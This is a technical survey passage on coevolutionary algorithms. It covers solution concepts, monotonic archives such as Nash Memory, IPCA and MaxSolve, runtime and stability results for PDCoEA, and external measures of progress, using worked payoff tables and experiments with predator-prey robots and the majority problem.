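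In *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Game*, Lehre and Lin (2025) found that algorithms with only one candidate and one test could not find the optimum of the game they studied in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Large populations, low mutation rates and a rule called pairwise dominance helped. Under this rule, one candidate-test pair beats another if its candidate does at least as well on its test as the other candidate would, and its test is at least as hard for its candidate as the other test.

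Low mutation rates don't necessarily contradict Branke and Rosenbusch's advice to give tests larger steps, because the problems are different and a larger step for one population isn't the same as more mutation for both. The pairwise dominance rule also has a limit. A pair that beats or ties with every other pair is a saddle point, and the A-B-C-D table doesn't have one. In that table, C with t3 beats B with t3, and A with t1 beats B with t1, so the rule would again remove B, the candidate the designer wants.

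## Keeping what has been found: archives, monotonic progress and stability

A coevolutionary algorithm can find the right answer and then lose it, as Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin proved for a best-worst-case problem. One remedy is to store every candidate and test that the search produces and work out the answer from the whole store. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) asked whether the best solutions that such an algorithm reports over time would keep improving. He found that this depends on the solution concept. Nash equilibrium guarantees it, but the concept that conventional coevolution implements does not.

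### How a rejected answer can come back

In the earlier payoff table, extra copies of t3 moved the highest average from A to C, and further tests can move it back. On t1, t2 and t3, A scores 10, 10 and 0, B always scores 4, C scores 0, 1 and 9, and D always scores 3. Suppose the search keeps everything it finds and weights all tests equally. It starts with t1 and t2, then finds three tests with the same payoffs as t3, then three more with the same payoffs as t1.

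| Tests known | A | B | C | D | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 and t2 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | A |
| Three like t3 added | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 3 | C |
| Three like t1 added | 6.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | A |

If the search keeps finding both kinds of test, the reported solution can alternate between A and C forever, even with a perfect memory.

The best worst case has the same weakness. A is the solution when only t1 and t2 are known, and B replaces it when t3 appears. If the search then finds a test on which all four candidates score 0, they tie and A is a solution again. C can be on the Pareto front while it is the only candidate, drop off when A appears and dominates it on t1 and t2, and return when t3 appears.

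Nash equilibrium avoids this because the reason for rejecting a mixture never goes away. In a game where both players choose from the same strategies, a mixture stops being an equilibrium when the search finds a strategy that does better against it than the mixture does against itself. That strategy stays in the store, so the mixture can never be an equilibrium again. In a game with two different sides, the argument applies to the pair of mixtures, one for each side, so one side's mixture can still return with a different partner.

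### What "better" means here

To say that reports improve, we need an ordering of solutions. Ficici derived one, called weak preference, from the solution concept itself. His definition needs a finite search space, and Jung and Rowe (2013), in *Convergence of preference functions*, give a variant that does not. Let a state of knowledge be everything the search has learned by some point, and let S(a) be the set of solutions given state a. Then y is at least as good as x if

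for every state a with x in S(a), there is a state b that contains a and has y in S(b).

Whenever x is a solution, further discoveries could still make y a solution. If there is an endless supply of tests like t1 and t3, A and C are each at least as good as the other, so moving between them isn't progress.

A solution concept is monotonic if no solution returns after the search has rejected it. Formally, if state b contains state a and state c contains b, any solution in both S(a) and S(c) must also be in S(b). Jung and Rowe prove that with such a concept, a new solution y never ranks equal to or below a rejected solution x. If it did, some later state would make x a solution again, which monotonicity rules out.

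Bucci and Pollack (2007), in *Thoughts on solution concepts*, restated this in order theory, the mathematics of rankings in which some items may not be comparable. They showed that monotonic concepts are convex, meaning that the states in which a given x is a solution have no gaps between them, and that one can represent weak preference as an ordering of sets, where a better solution corresponds to a larger set that contains the smaller one. Algorithms that climb this ordering are prone to bloat, which Bucci and Pollack suggest could explain the bloat that researchers had repeatedly seen in practice.

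A monotonic solution concept doesn't guarantee that the search approaches a final answer. In the "greater than" game, players pick whole numbers and the larger number wins. If the solution is the largest number found so far, every change is an improvement and no rejected number returns. But every whole number loses to a larger one, so there is no final answer for the search to approach.

The Pareto front has the opposite properties. Jung and Rowe prove that, with a finite number of candidates, it eventually settles on the right set, although candidates can leave and return along the way. That guarantee may be more useful if only the final answer matters. Ficici proposed a modified Pareto criterion that keeps rejected candidates out. Jung and Rowe object that it breaks ties by the order in which the search ran the tests, so it wouldn't work if several populations pooled their results.

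A fixed pass mark has both properties. If a solution is any candidate that has scored at least θ on every test so far, a single score below θ permanently rules a candidate out. Jung and Rowe prove that this criterion also settles on the right answer, even with infinitely many candidates and tests. However, the designer must be able to name an acceptable score, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between candidates that meet it.

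### Nash Memory

Storing everything soon becomes expensive, so researchers have designed archives that store less. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed Nash Memory to prevent forgetting. It stores two sets of strategies. N contains the strategies in the current mixture, and M contains others that may be useful later. Each update has four steps:

1. The search proposes a strategy, which plays against the mixture in N.
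2. If its average payoff is positive, the archive admits it. Otherwise the archive rejects it.
3. The program computes a Nash equilibrium for the game between the newcomer and everything in N and M.
4. The strategies that this equilibrium uses become the new N, and the rest go into M. If M exceeds its size limit, the program deletes some of them.

The next table applies these steps to the variant of rock-paper-scissors with a well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper.

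| Newcomer | N after the update | M after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Empty |
| Paper | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | Rock, paper and scissors, a third each | Empty |
| Well | Paper, scissors and well, a third each | Rock |

When scissors arrives, the archive needs the stored copy of rock to find the right mixture. Without M, it would compare only scissors and paper and keep scissors. Rock would then replace scissors, paper would replace rock, and the archive would repeat the cycle it was designed to prevent.

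De Jong notes that N is certain to improve monotonically only if M has no size limit. With a limit, the program may delete a strategy it needs later. That failure comes from missing information, since the solution concept is the same with or without the limit.

The original archive works only for symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies available. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extends it to games in which the players have different strategies available.

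### The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) is for designers who want the Pareto front on pass-or-fail tests. He defines progress by the sets of tests that a single stored candidate can pass. Every change to the archive must add at least one such set and lose none.

Storing only the current front doesn't achieve this. Suppose a candidate passes test u and fails test v, and the archive deletes u because every current candidate passes it. A newcomer then passes v and fails u. Without u, the newcomer seems to dominate the old candidate and replaces it, leaving no candidate that passes u. Storing several layers of runners-up, with the tests that separate them, only delays the problem. For any number of layers, de Jong constructs a sequence of newcomers that eventually displaces every candidate able to pass the first test.

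IPCA therefore deletes dominated candidates but keeps the tests. It admits a newcomer if no stored candidate dominates it or has identical results. If a newcomer doesn't qualify on the stored tests, IPCA checks whether adding new tests from the same batch would make it qualify, and if so admits it with the tests needed. It also admits a candidate that has passed every stored test, together with the first new test that defeats it.

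In the earlier pass-or-fail table, A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, B passes 1 and 2, and C passes 1 and 4. Suppose the archive contains B and test 2. If A arrives with test 3, IPCA admits both, because A passes test 3 and B fails it. A now dominates B, so IPCA deletes B. C fails tests 2 and 3, so IPCA would reject it on those alone. If test 4 arrives in the same batch as C, IPCA admits both, because C passes test 4 and A fails it. If test 4 arrives one batch later, IPCA may already have discarded C. The guarantee covers only candidates that the archive has admitted, which may not include everything useful that the search has found.

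The number of tests can also become a problem. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, de Jong and Pollack show that at most n² tests are enough to reveal every detectable difference among n candidates, or up to 10,000 tests for 100 candidates. IPCA may accumulate more over a long run because it also keeps tests admitted for candidates it has since deleted.

De Jong and Pollack wanted to compare candidates more accurately. They prove that a test set revealing all the differences between candidates ranks them exactly as the problem's hidden objectives would, provided that each improvement on an objective shows up on some test and no test shows a false improvement. But in preliminary experiments, admitting every non-dominated newcomer could still cause regress, so their algorithm, DELPHI, lets a newcomer replace only a candidate that it dominates. This rule is enough if one candidate is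 best on every objective, but if there are trade-offs, it can reject newcomers that are better on some objectives and worse on others.

### MaxSolve and the two meanings of monotonic

MaxSolve, also by de Jong, searches for candidates with the highest average score. It stores a limited number of candidates and uses pass-or-fail results. After each batch, it counts how many of the stored and new tests each candidate passes, keeps the candidates with the highest counts, and discards tests that none of the kept candidates passes. The highest count can't fall, because the top candidate and all the tests it passes stay in the archive unless another candidate passes more.

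De Jong reports that MaxSolve was more efficient than IPCA on a test problem for a range of parameter settings. The comparison covers only one problem, and the two archives have different goals, so being more efficient doesn't make MaxSolve a substitute for IPCA when someone needs a complete Pareto front.

De Jong's guarantee is compatible with Ficici's result that the highest average isn't monotonic, though the two seem to conflict. To see why, count a score of 5 or more as a pass, so that A passes t1 and t2, C passes only t3, and B and D pass nothing. Suppose MaxSolve has room for two candidates and the tests arrive in the same order as before.

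| Tests known | Passed by A | Passed by C | Candidate reported | Highest count | As a share of known tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 and t2 | 2 | 0 | A | 2 | 100% |
| Three like t3 added | 2 | 3 | C | 3 | 60% |
| Three like t1 added | 5 | 3 | A | 5 | 62.5% |

The highest count rises from 2 to 3 to 5, as required by de Jong's guarantee, which is about a score on the tests in the archive. But the reported candidate changes from A to C and back to A, which violates Ficici's condition on which candidates are solutions.

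The designer probably wants a high pass rate on the tests that the candidate will encounter in use, and neither ordering measures this. If tests like t3 are rare in practice, replacing A with C greatly lowers this pass rate even though the count increases.

### What the guarantees leave out

These archives rely on the search to supply good new candidates. A run that finds one improvement in a million generations can satisfy a monotonic guarantee and still be useless. The archives also rely on accurate results. A weak strategy could enter Nash Memory through a lucky win, and one wrong result could lead IPCA to delete a good candidate.

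Checking newcomers can also slow the search. Suppose a designer has a budget of 100,000 encounters. If each newcomer faces 1,000 stored tests, the search can try only 100 newcomers. If each faces a random sample of 50 tests instead, the search can try 2,000. It would make more mistakes in comparing them, but might still find a much better candidate.

Elena Popovici and Kenneth De Jong (not the Edwin de Jong who designed IPCA) addressed this issue in *Monotonicity versus performance in co-optimization* (2009). A monotonic method can easily perform worse than a non-monotonic one. Suppose one method reports solutions with true values of 10, 11, 12 and 13, while another reports solutions with true values of 50, 40, 60 and 45. Only the first is monotonic, but a designer who has to stop after any of the four reports should prefer the second.

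### Choosing which candidate to report

When a run ends, someone has to choose an answer from a table of payoffs that usually has many gaps. Suppose the designer wants the candidate with the highest minimum payoff over four tests. Candidate X has payoffs for all four, and the lowest is 3. Candidate Y has a payoff for only one test, and it is 6. Choosing the highest observed minimum would favour Y.

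Whether that is sensible depends on what the missing results are likely to be. If each payoff is an independent roll of a fair die, Y's lowest payoff on the three remaining tests averages 441/216, or about 2.04. Y has only a one-in-eight chance of beating X's guaranteed 3, so the designer should report X. If payoffs on different tests are usually similar, Y might be the better choice.

Two algorithms could therefore run the same encounters and still perform differently because they choose their final answers differently. Popovici, Winston and Bucci studied the practicality of optimal output rules in 2011. Popovici and Winston later covered worst-case problems in *A framework for co-optimization algorithm performance and its application to worst-case optimization*. In the dice example, the best rule follows from the assumed distribution of payoffs, so a designer who wants an optimal rule first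 needs a believable model of the problem.

### Can one algorithm be better on average over all problems?

For ordinary optimisation, the No-Free-Lunch theorem rules this out. In Service's summary, all black-box techniques, which learn about a function only by evaluating points, perform equally well when averaged over all functions.

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), David Wolpert and William Macready showed that coevolution can be different. In a small invented example of this, two candidates each face two pass-or-fail tests, so there are 16 possible tables of results. The goal is to find a candidate that passes both tests, and each algorithm can look at only two results before choosing.

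- The first algorithm runs candidate 1 on both tests. If candidate 1 passes both, the algorithm reports it, and otherwise it reports candidate 2. It succeeds on 7 of the 16 tables.
- The second algorithm runs both candidates on test 1 and reports one that passes, if there is one. It succeeds on 6 of the 16.

The first algorithm does better because it can rule candidate 1 in or out, whereas the second always has to guess about test 2. The first succeeds on every table that has a candidate passing both tests. In ordinary optimisation, evaluating a point gives its full value, so an algorithm never has to choose between finishing the evaluation of one candidate and starting on another.

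Service and his adviser, Daniel Tauritz, developed a framework for proving which classes of coevolutionary problem have a No-Free-Lunch result. These results show that the choice of encounters can matter even without prior knowledge of the problem. But the average gives equal weight to every possible table, including the many that look like random noise. An algorithm with a small advantage on that average could easily do worse on chess.

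### How soon the search finds an equilibrium, and how soon it loses it

Per Kristian Lehre and colleagues at the University of Birmingham study runtime, the number of steps an algorithm needs to find a solution. Lehre began with the Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm (PDCoEA) on Bilinear, a game with a saddle point, played over bit strings. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025), later runtime results cover symmetric zero-sum games, some combinatorial games, pass-or-fail problems and potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change strategy.

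Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms*, analysed RLS-PD, a local search that also uses pairwise dominance. They proved that on a Bilinear problem it finds the Nash equilibrium and then loses it, and that the times taken to find and lose it are highly concentrated, meaning that large deviations from their expected values are very unlikely. The loss is therefore typical for this algorithm on this problem, and rerunning it is unlikely to help.

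Benford and Lehre ask how much mutation an algorithm can have without losing an equilibrium in this way. They study strict Nash equilibria, in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Their model has two populations of λ individuals each, and therefore λ² possible pairs. Let γ be a share of those pairs. An algorithm is γ-stable if, whenever at least that share of pairs is at the equilibrium,

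P(the share falls to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations) ≤ e^(−δλ)

for some positive δ that doesn't depend on λ. The time covered by the guarantee grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the populations squares it.

### How much mutation PDCoEA can tolerate

To produce each new pair, PDCoEA draws two pairs at random. It selects the first if it pairwise dominates the second, and otherwise selects the second, then mutates both members of the selected pair. If a game has a single strict equilibrium and a share s of each population is at that equilibrium, what share of the next generation will be at the equilibrium?

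Both of the candidates drawn are at the equilibrium with probability s², and then the selected one certainly is. With probability 2s(1 − s), only one of them is. In that case PDCoEA is sure to select the right one if the test in the first pair is at the equilibrium, which has probability s. Otherwise, in the worst case, it always selects the wrong one. The share of selected candidates at the equilibrium is therefore at least

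s² + 2s(1 − s) · s = s²(3 − 2s)

The same calculation applies to the tests. If three-quarters of each population is at the equilibrium, selection raises that share to at least 84.4%. Mutation then changes some of the copies. For the share to stay at 75% or more, at least 8/9 of the copies must remain unchanged, because 84.4% × 8/9 = 75%.

| Share of each population at the equilibrium | Share after selection, worst case | Copies that mutation can change without lowering the original share |
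|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | None, since the share already falls |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 64.8% | 7.4% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7.4% |

Benford and Lehre express the limit through q, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. PDCoEA is γ-stable if

q > 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)²

If the two populations have equal shares at the equilibrium, γ = s², and the formula gives the limits in the table. Benford and Lehre's proof also covers unequal shares. They show that the bound cannot be improved for games with a single strict equilibrium, because PDCoEA is not stable below it on some games.

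These limits are strict in practice. A common setting for a string of n bits is to flip each bit with probability 1/n, or one bit per string on average. On a long string, this leaves about 37% of copies unchanged, but PDCoEA needs at least 89%. It also makes q about 13.5%. Benford and Lehre prove that if q is below 25%, any algorithm in their model that selects from two sampled individuals on each side will quickly lose nearly all copies of a single solution, provided that the strings are long and the populations large enough. For their guarantee to apply to PDCoEA, mutation must flip fewer than about 0.12 bits per string on average.

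Stronger selection allows more mutation. Benford and Lehre also analyse a tournament algorithm that samples individuals from each population and selects the one whose worst payoff against a sample of opponents is highest. With ten individuals and ten opponents, in a zero-sum game with a quarter of the pairs at the equilibrium, the guarantee requires only about 53% of copies to remain unchanged. But in Hawk-Dove, strong selection drove the population away from its mixed equilibrium. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of equilibrium a game has before adjusting selection strength.

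The failure in these results doesn't fit Ficici's thesis very well. The payoffs, the selection rule and the intended criterion can all stay the same while a change in mutation strength determines whether the algorithm keeps a solution it has found. It is simpler to call this a badly chosen search setting than to say that the stronger mutation changes the implemented solution concept.

### How far the stability results reach

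Benford and Lehre tested their bounds on three zero-sum games with known equilibria. They placed copies of the equilibrium in populations of 10,000 and ran each combination of settings 25 times. In every game, the observed boundary between stable and unstable settings fell between their theoretical bounds. But each run lasted only 400,000 payoff evaluations, which is about 13 generations because PDCoEA needs three payoffs per selection in a zero-sum game. The experiments can detect a rapid loss, but they provide little evidence about the exponentially long times in the theory.

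The theory also offers no protection when the search first finds an equilibrium, which may be when a designer most needs it. There may be only one copy of each part at that point, and the worst-case calculation for PDCoEA gives no protection until copies make up about half of each population. Benford and Lehre acknowledge this and call for algorithms guaranteed to keep even a tiny share. In their experiments, some combinations of game and algorithm did keep very small shares, so the worst case does not always occur.

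If the equilibrium survives, it is easy to report in a zero-sum game where it is unique. Benford and Lehre choose the individual on each side with the best worst-case payoff against the current opposing population. This rule always selects the equilibrium when both parts of it are present. They also prove that an algorithm with a good runtime and this kind of stability has low average regret, which measures how much the players could have gained by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

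All of this requires an equilibrium in single strategies, which neither rock-paper-scissors nor the A-B-C-D table has. For those games, a designer can use an archive that stores a mixture of strategies, such as Nash Memory, but it must be large enough to keep strategies that may have to return to the mixture later.

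## Measuring progress against the intended goal

An archive can keep an algorithm from getting worse by the archive's own ordering, but the designer also needs to know whether the candidates are getting better by the intended criterion. The score that drives selection, called the internal measure, can't show this. An external measure is a score computed outside the algorithm, on opponents or tests the evaluator chooses, to judge the result against the goal.

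### Why a rising score is ambiguous

In this invented example, a predator and its prey each have a single skill level, and the predator's chance of a catch is 50% plus one percentage point for every point by which its skill exceeds the prey's. A run starts in the first row and could later be in any of the others.

| State of the run | Predators' skill | Prey's skill | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
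| Start | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Both sides improve equally | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Both sides get worse, prey faster | 15 | 5 | 60% |
| Both sides improve, prey faster | 50 | 70 | 30% |

The worst predators in the table have the highest catch rate. A flat score can mean that neither side has improved or that both have tripled their skill.

Simione and Nolfi's robots showed a pattern like the one in the last row. The predators' average score against current prey fell over the run. Predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. That comparison keeps the predators fixed, so it shows only that the prey had become harder to catch. Testing whether the predators had also improved requires keeping the prey fixed and changing the predators. When Simione and Nolfi did this, later predators generally did better than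 earlier ones.

### Three kinds of progress

Miconi (2007) argues in *The Road to Everywhere* that a claim that one individual is better than another needs both a criterion and a reference set of opponents. The criterion is roughly what Ficici calls a solution concept. A direct match between the two individuals is not enough. If A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats only A, a direct match ranks Z above A, which is unlikely to be what the designer intends.

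Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by their reference sets:

- Local progress means that new individuals do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents the run has met so far.
- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

Selection directly produces only local progress. An archive can add historical progress by keeping old opponents in the selection process. No mechanism can enforce global progress in the same way, because doing so would require opponents that nobody has found yet. Miconi thinks that most people nevertheless want global progress from coevolution, and that early researchers often assumed it would follow from local and historical progress.

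He describes a monotonic solution concept as one in which historical progress implies global progress. This is a helpful way to remember Ficici's result, but it holds only if "better" is defined by the solution concept. In the earlier example of Nash Memory, which added a well to rock-paper-scissors, the archive's answer was rock, then paper, then two successive mixtures. Each replacement was progress by the Nash criterion. But the four answers average −0.25, 0.25, −0.08 and 0.08 against all four moves in equal proportion. A designer who measured progress by that average would conclude that the archive had discarded its best answer, paper.

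### Better against ancestors, worse against strangers

Historical and global progress can also diverge in practice. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races arise in artificial evolution. As Miconi recounts, they compared ordinary coevolution, in which each robot met the current champion of the other species, with a version in which it also met earlier champions. Rosin and Belew had already proposed keeping an archive of earlier champions, called the Hall of Fame.

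The robots that had trained against a Hall of Fame of past champions were significantly better at beating their own ancestors' opponents. But Miconi and Channon write in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that in the more complex settings, robots from ordinary coevolution beat Hall of Fame robots more often than they lost to them.

Their explanation is that the selection process "ossifies". If a robot's opponents are drawn evenly from all past champions, the newest champion makes up a tenth of them after ten generations and a thousandth after a thousand. Selection increasingly favours robots suited to the history of one particular run. Simione and Nolfi add that the growing set of old opponents can make the search settle too early on a local optimum.

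The Hall of Fame robots' success against old opponents was also weak evidence, because selection had rewarded that success. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, compares relying on such evidence to the common machine learning mistake of testing a system on its training data. He finds the same mistake in most standard methods for analysing coevolution.

The experiment fits poorly with a simple version of Ficici's thesis. Both algorithms scored robots by how well they did against their opponents, but they used different opponents. One can still call this a mismatch of solution concepts, since "highest average" is fully specified only once someone chooses the distribution of tests, but a designer who looked only at the scoring formula would not find the fault.

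### Matches across generations

Researchers usually look for progress by saving the champion of each generation and having champions from different generations play each other. Cliff and Miller's CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponents") plots show how each champion does against all earlier opponents. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds the later opponents, so that every champion of one population meets every champion of the other.

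The results form a square grid. If a run makes perfect progress, each champion beats every earlier opponent, and each population's wins fill one half of the square. Real grids are patchier. Filling the whole grid also takes a lot of computation, since a run of 500 generations requires 250,000 matches. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, use only about every tenth champion, which reduces this to 2,500 matches. They argue that this also makes long-term patterns easier to see.

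Miconi and Channon tried this on simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. In one run, almost all of one population's sampled champions after about the twelfth had similar patterns of wins and losses. Miconi and Channon take this as a sign that the population had settled on one type of creature and was making only small adjustments. The grid also shows forgetting, where a later champion loses to an opponent that an earlier one could beat.

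A complete grid is compatible with several solution concepts. An analyst can take the average of each row, its minimum, or the set of rows that no other row dominates, and commits to a solution concept only when reducing the grid to a ranking. Ranking by wins assumes that the goal is the highest average, with the run's own champions as the distribution of tests. If the run produced 300 near-copies of one strategy, each copy counts as a separate test.

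*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) raises another objection to counting wins. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. The paper uses Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament instead. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy, and a later champion joins the list only if it beats every dominant strategy already on it. This takes far fewer matches, since the list is usually much shorter than the full set of champions.

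The dominance tournament counts a new player as progress only if it beats every earlier player on a list of dominant players. This makes it good at exposing cycles. If a population moves from rock to paper to scissors and back, paper joins the list after rock, but scissors doesn't because it loses to rock, and nothing joins after that. The same rule can miss progress toward other goals. The mixed Nash solution of rock-paper-scissors only draws with rock and paper on average, so it would never join the list, and a designer who wanted that mixture could find it and see no progress. A player left off the list may also beat the latest one on it, as scissors beats paper.

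All these methods use the record of a single run. The later opponents in a master tournament are at least new to the earlier champions, so doing better against them is some evidence of global progress. But they come from the same lineage, and if the run stays in a small part of the search space, so do all the opponents in the tournament.

### Opponents from outside the run

To cover more strategies than a single run explores, Miconi and Channon test its champions against opponents from independent runs of the algorithm. These runs start from different random populations and may discover strategies that the original run never encountered. However, if the encoding or the mutation operator makes some strategies hard to reach, the independent runs will tend to miss them too.

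Human-made opponents avoid part of this problem. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. A large language model wrote and modified the programs, and in each round the algorithm evolved a new one to defeat the champions of all previous rounds. The researchers measured how general the champions were by testing them against human-written programs kept out of training.

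Programs from a single round were specialists. Any one of them beat only about 28% of the 294 human programs, although together they beat or drew with 283. Over many rounds of training against past champions, the champions became more general and performed better against outsiders. This finding is not directly comparable with Nolfi and Floreano's apparently opposite result, because Kumar and colleagues compared many rounds with one, whereas Nolfi and Floreano compared coevolution with and without old champions.

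How well the specialists did depends on the form of the solution. If the solution is a single program that has to face any opponent, the relevant figure is 28%, and the search did badly. If it is a set from which the user can pick after seeing the opponent, the relevant figure is 96%, though part of the gap arises because this figure counts draws and the 28% does not. An evaluation that reported only the specialists' combined result would hide the weakness from someone who needs one program.

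Measuring progress by the average score against outside opponents again takes the highest average as the goal, but over a different distribution of opponents. Human programmers tend to copy successful designs, so a collection of their programs may contain some strategies many times and others not at all. If a designer runs 50 versions of an algorithm and keeps the one that scores best against the outside opponents, that score has become a selection criterion and is no longer an external measure. The designer then needs new opponents to test the chosen version.

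Testing against many outsiders also takes time, so Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict a program's generality from its source code, without running any battles. The model accounted for about 46% of the variation in generality among programs it had not been trained on. That might be accurate enough to discard weak candidates early, but not to choose between two good ones.

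### Testing everything: the majority experiment

If a problem is small enough, the designer can run every test instead of a sample. Yo and de Jong chose the nine-cell majority problem for this reason, since it has only 512 starting rows. A rule updates each cell based on that cell and two neighbours on each side. These five cells have 32 possible patterns, so there are 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. Testing all the rules is impractical, but testing one rule on all 512 rows is quick.

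With 100 rules in the population, the baseline, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, needed 51,200 trials per generation. The coevolutionary versions, with 64 rows, needed 6,400, so Yo and de Jong compared one generation of the baseline with eight generations of coevolution. They ran each version ten times, for up to 200 generations.

The four coevolutionary versions differed in the internal measure, which they applied to both rules and rows:

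- Average score is the simple share of passes or, for a test, of failures.
- Weighted score gives a candidate more credit for a test that few others pass, and a test more credit for defeating a strong candidate.
- Average informativeness is 70% average score and 30% a count of distinctions. A test makes a distinction when one candidate passes it and another fails it. A candidate makes one when it passes one test and fails another.
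- Weighted informativeness is the same, except that a distinction made by k individuals earns each of them only 1/k.

Both versions of informativeness rescale the distinction counts to between 0 and 1 before adding them. The next table shows the four measures for the earlier pass-or-fail example, in which A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, B passes 1 and 2, C passes 1 and 4, and D passes only 1.

| Candidate | Average score | Weighted score | Average informativeness | Weighted informativeness |
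|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.636 | 0.525 | 0.645 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.650 | 0.530 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Correlation with the average score | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

If these four tests were the only ones and the goal were the highest average, the average score would be the best internal measure. C scores slightly higher than A on weighted informativeness, and B scores higher than A on average informativeness, even though A passes every test that B passes.

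In the experiment, however, weighted informativeness found the best rules and the plain average did worst. Weighted informativeness progressed as fast per generation as the baseline while using an eighth of the trials, and the other three were slower.

The formula that would be perfect if all the tests were used therefore performed worst when the selection of tests evolved. A likely reason is that weighted informativeness keeps a more useful set of tests, because it gives a low score to tests that only repeat the distinctions others make. In the small example, tests 3 and 4 both have an average score of 0.75, but weighted informativeness gives test 4 a score of 0.825 and test 3 a score of 0.725, because test 4 is the only one that C passes and A fails. Since Yo and de Jong used the same measure for rules and rows, their results don't show which population benefited.

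### How much the statistics can support

Yo and de Jong report p-values as small as 7 × 10⁻⁸¹ for the advantage of weighted informativeness. The p-values come from t-tests comparing two methods, in which they averaged each generation's best score over the ten runs and paired the averages by generation.

Successive generations aren't independent, so a method that gets ahead by luck in generation 20 will probably still be ahead in generation 21. Averaging over the runs also removes the differences between them, and without those differences a test can't show whether ten more runs would give the same result.

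A sounder test would reduce each run to one number, such as its final score, and compare the ten numbers from one method with the ten from the other. With ten runs per method, the smallest one-sided p-value any rank test can give is one in 184,756, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which occurs when every run with one method beats every run with the other. The advantage of weighted informativeness may well be real, since it appeared consistently, but readers can learn very little from the published p-values about how confident to be in it.

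Yo and de Jong's other experiments are a better guide. The researchers report broadly similar results for rows of 7 and 11 cells, although the scores of the other three methods did not differ significantly with 11 cells. They also evolved small programs to decide whether the number of ones among six inputs is odd. Weighted informativeness was again the best of the four coevolutionary methods, but the baseline that used every test beat all four.

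They suggest several reasons, including that the programs and the tests had very different structures and that the baseline's settings were already well tuned. Six inputs also give only 64 combinations to test, so coevolution could save much less work.

### Comparing internal and external scores

The final scores don't show when or why an algorithm went wrong. For that, Yo and de Jong used the objective fitness correlation, which de Jong (2007) had introduced. In each generation, let sᵢ be candidate i's internal score and oᵢ its score on all the tests, with averages s̄ and ō. The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

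OFC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(oᵢ − ō)²)

A value of 1 means that the internal and external scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship. A value of 0 means they have no linear relationship, and below 0 selection tends to favour the wrong candidates. De Jong found that the correlation varied a lot during a run and that high values coincided with periods when the candidates were actually improving.

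In the majority experiment, the correlation started high under all four measures because a random population of rows is a fair sample of all the rows. It fell as the rows evolved away from that sample. It stayed highest with weighted informativeness, which fits the results for the rules themselves. On the odd-or-even problem, the correlation showed no clear pattern.

The correlation is computed over the whole population, but selection depends mostly on the top-ranked candidates. In the small table, weighted informativeness has a correlation of 0.86 but still ranks the wrong candidate first. The measure also needs a single external score for each candidate. A designer can supply one when the goal is the highest average or the best worst case, but it is less clear what the score should be when the solution is a Pareto front or a mixture.

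A high correlation is reassuring only if the external score uses the intended criterion. In the earlier payoff table, A has the highest average and B has the best worst case. An algorithm that selects by the average over its three tests has a correlation of 1 if the external score is also the average. If the designer wants the best worst case and uses the worst-case payoff as the external score, the correlation is −0.46. The algorithm behaves the same way in both cases, but only the second measurement reveals the mismatch.

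Even exhaustive testing involves a choice of weights. Yo and de Jong counted all 512 rows equally, and in 252 of them the vote is five to four, the closest possible. These close votes therefore make up about half of the external score. If the test instead gave equal weight to each number of ones from 0 to 9, they would make up a fifth, and a different rule might score highest.

### Predators and prey, with a validation set

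No complete list of tests exists for robots that chase each other, so measuring their progress takes a combination of methods. In 2019, Simione and Nolfi used several of these methods to test an algorithm that splits the opponents into a training set and a validation set, as is done in machine learning. The algorithm evolves ten robots against ten training opponents for 100 generations, then ranks the old and new robots by their results against all 80 opponents. It drops robots that have improved against the training opponents but got worse against the others.

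They compared this Standard algorithm with two others. The Simplified version kept the split between training and validation but replaced the grouping of opponents and the weighted ranking with plain averages. The Vanilla version evaluated every robot against all 80 opponents, without a split. Each algorithm ran five times for 150,000 generations.

The Vanilla robots made no historical progress and essentially no global progress. With the Standard algorithm, predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier, and the prey kept improving for longer. The Simplified algorithm made progress for about as long, but in matches between algorithms, the Standard robots outperformed both the others.

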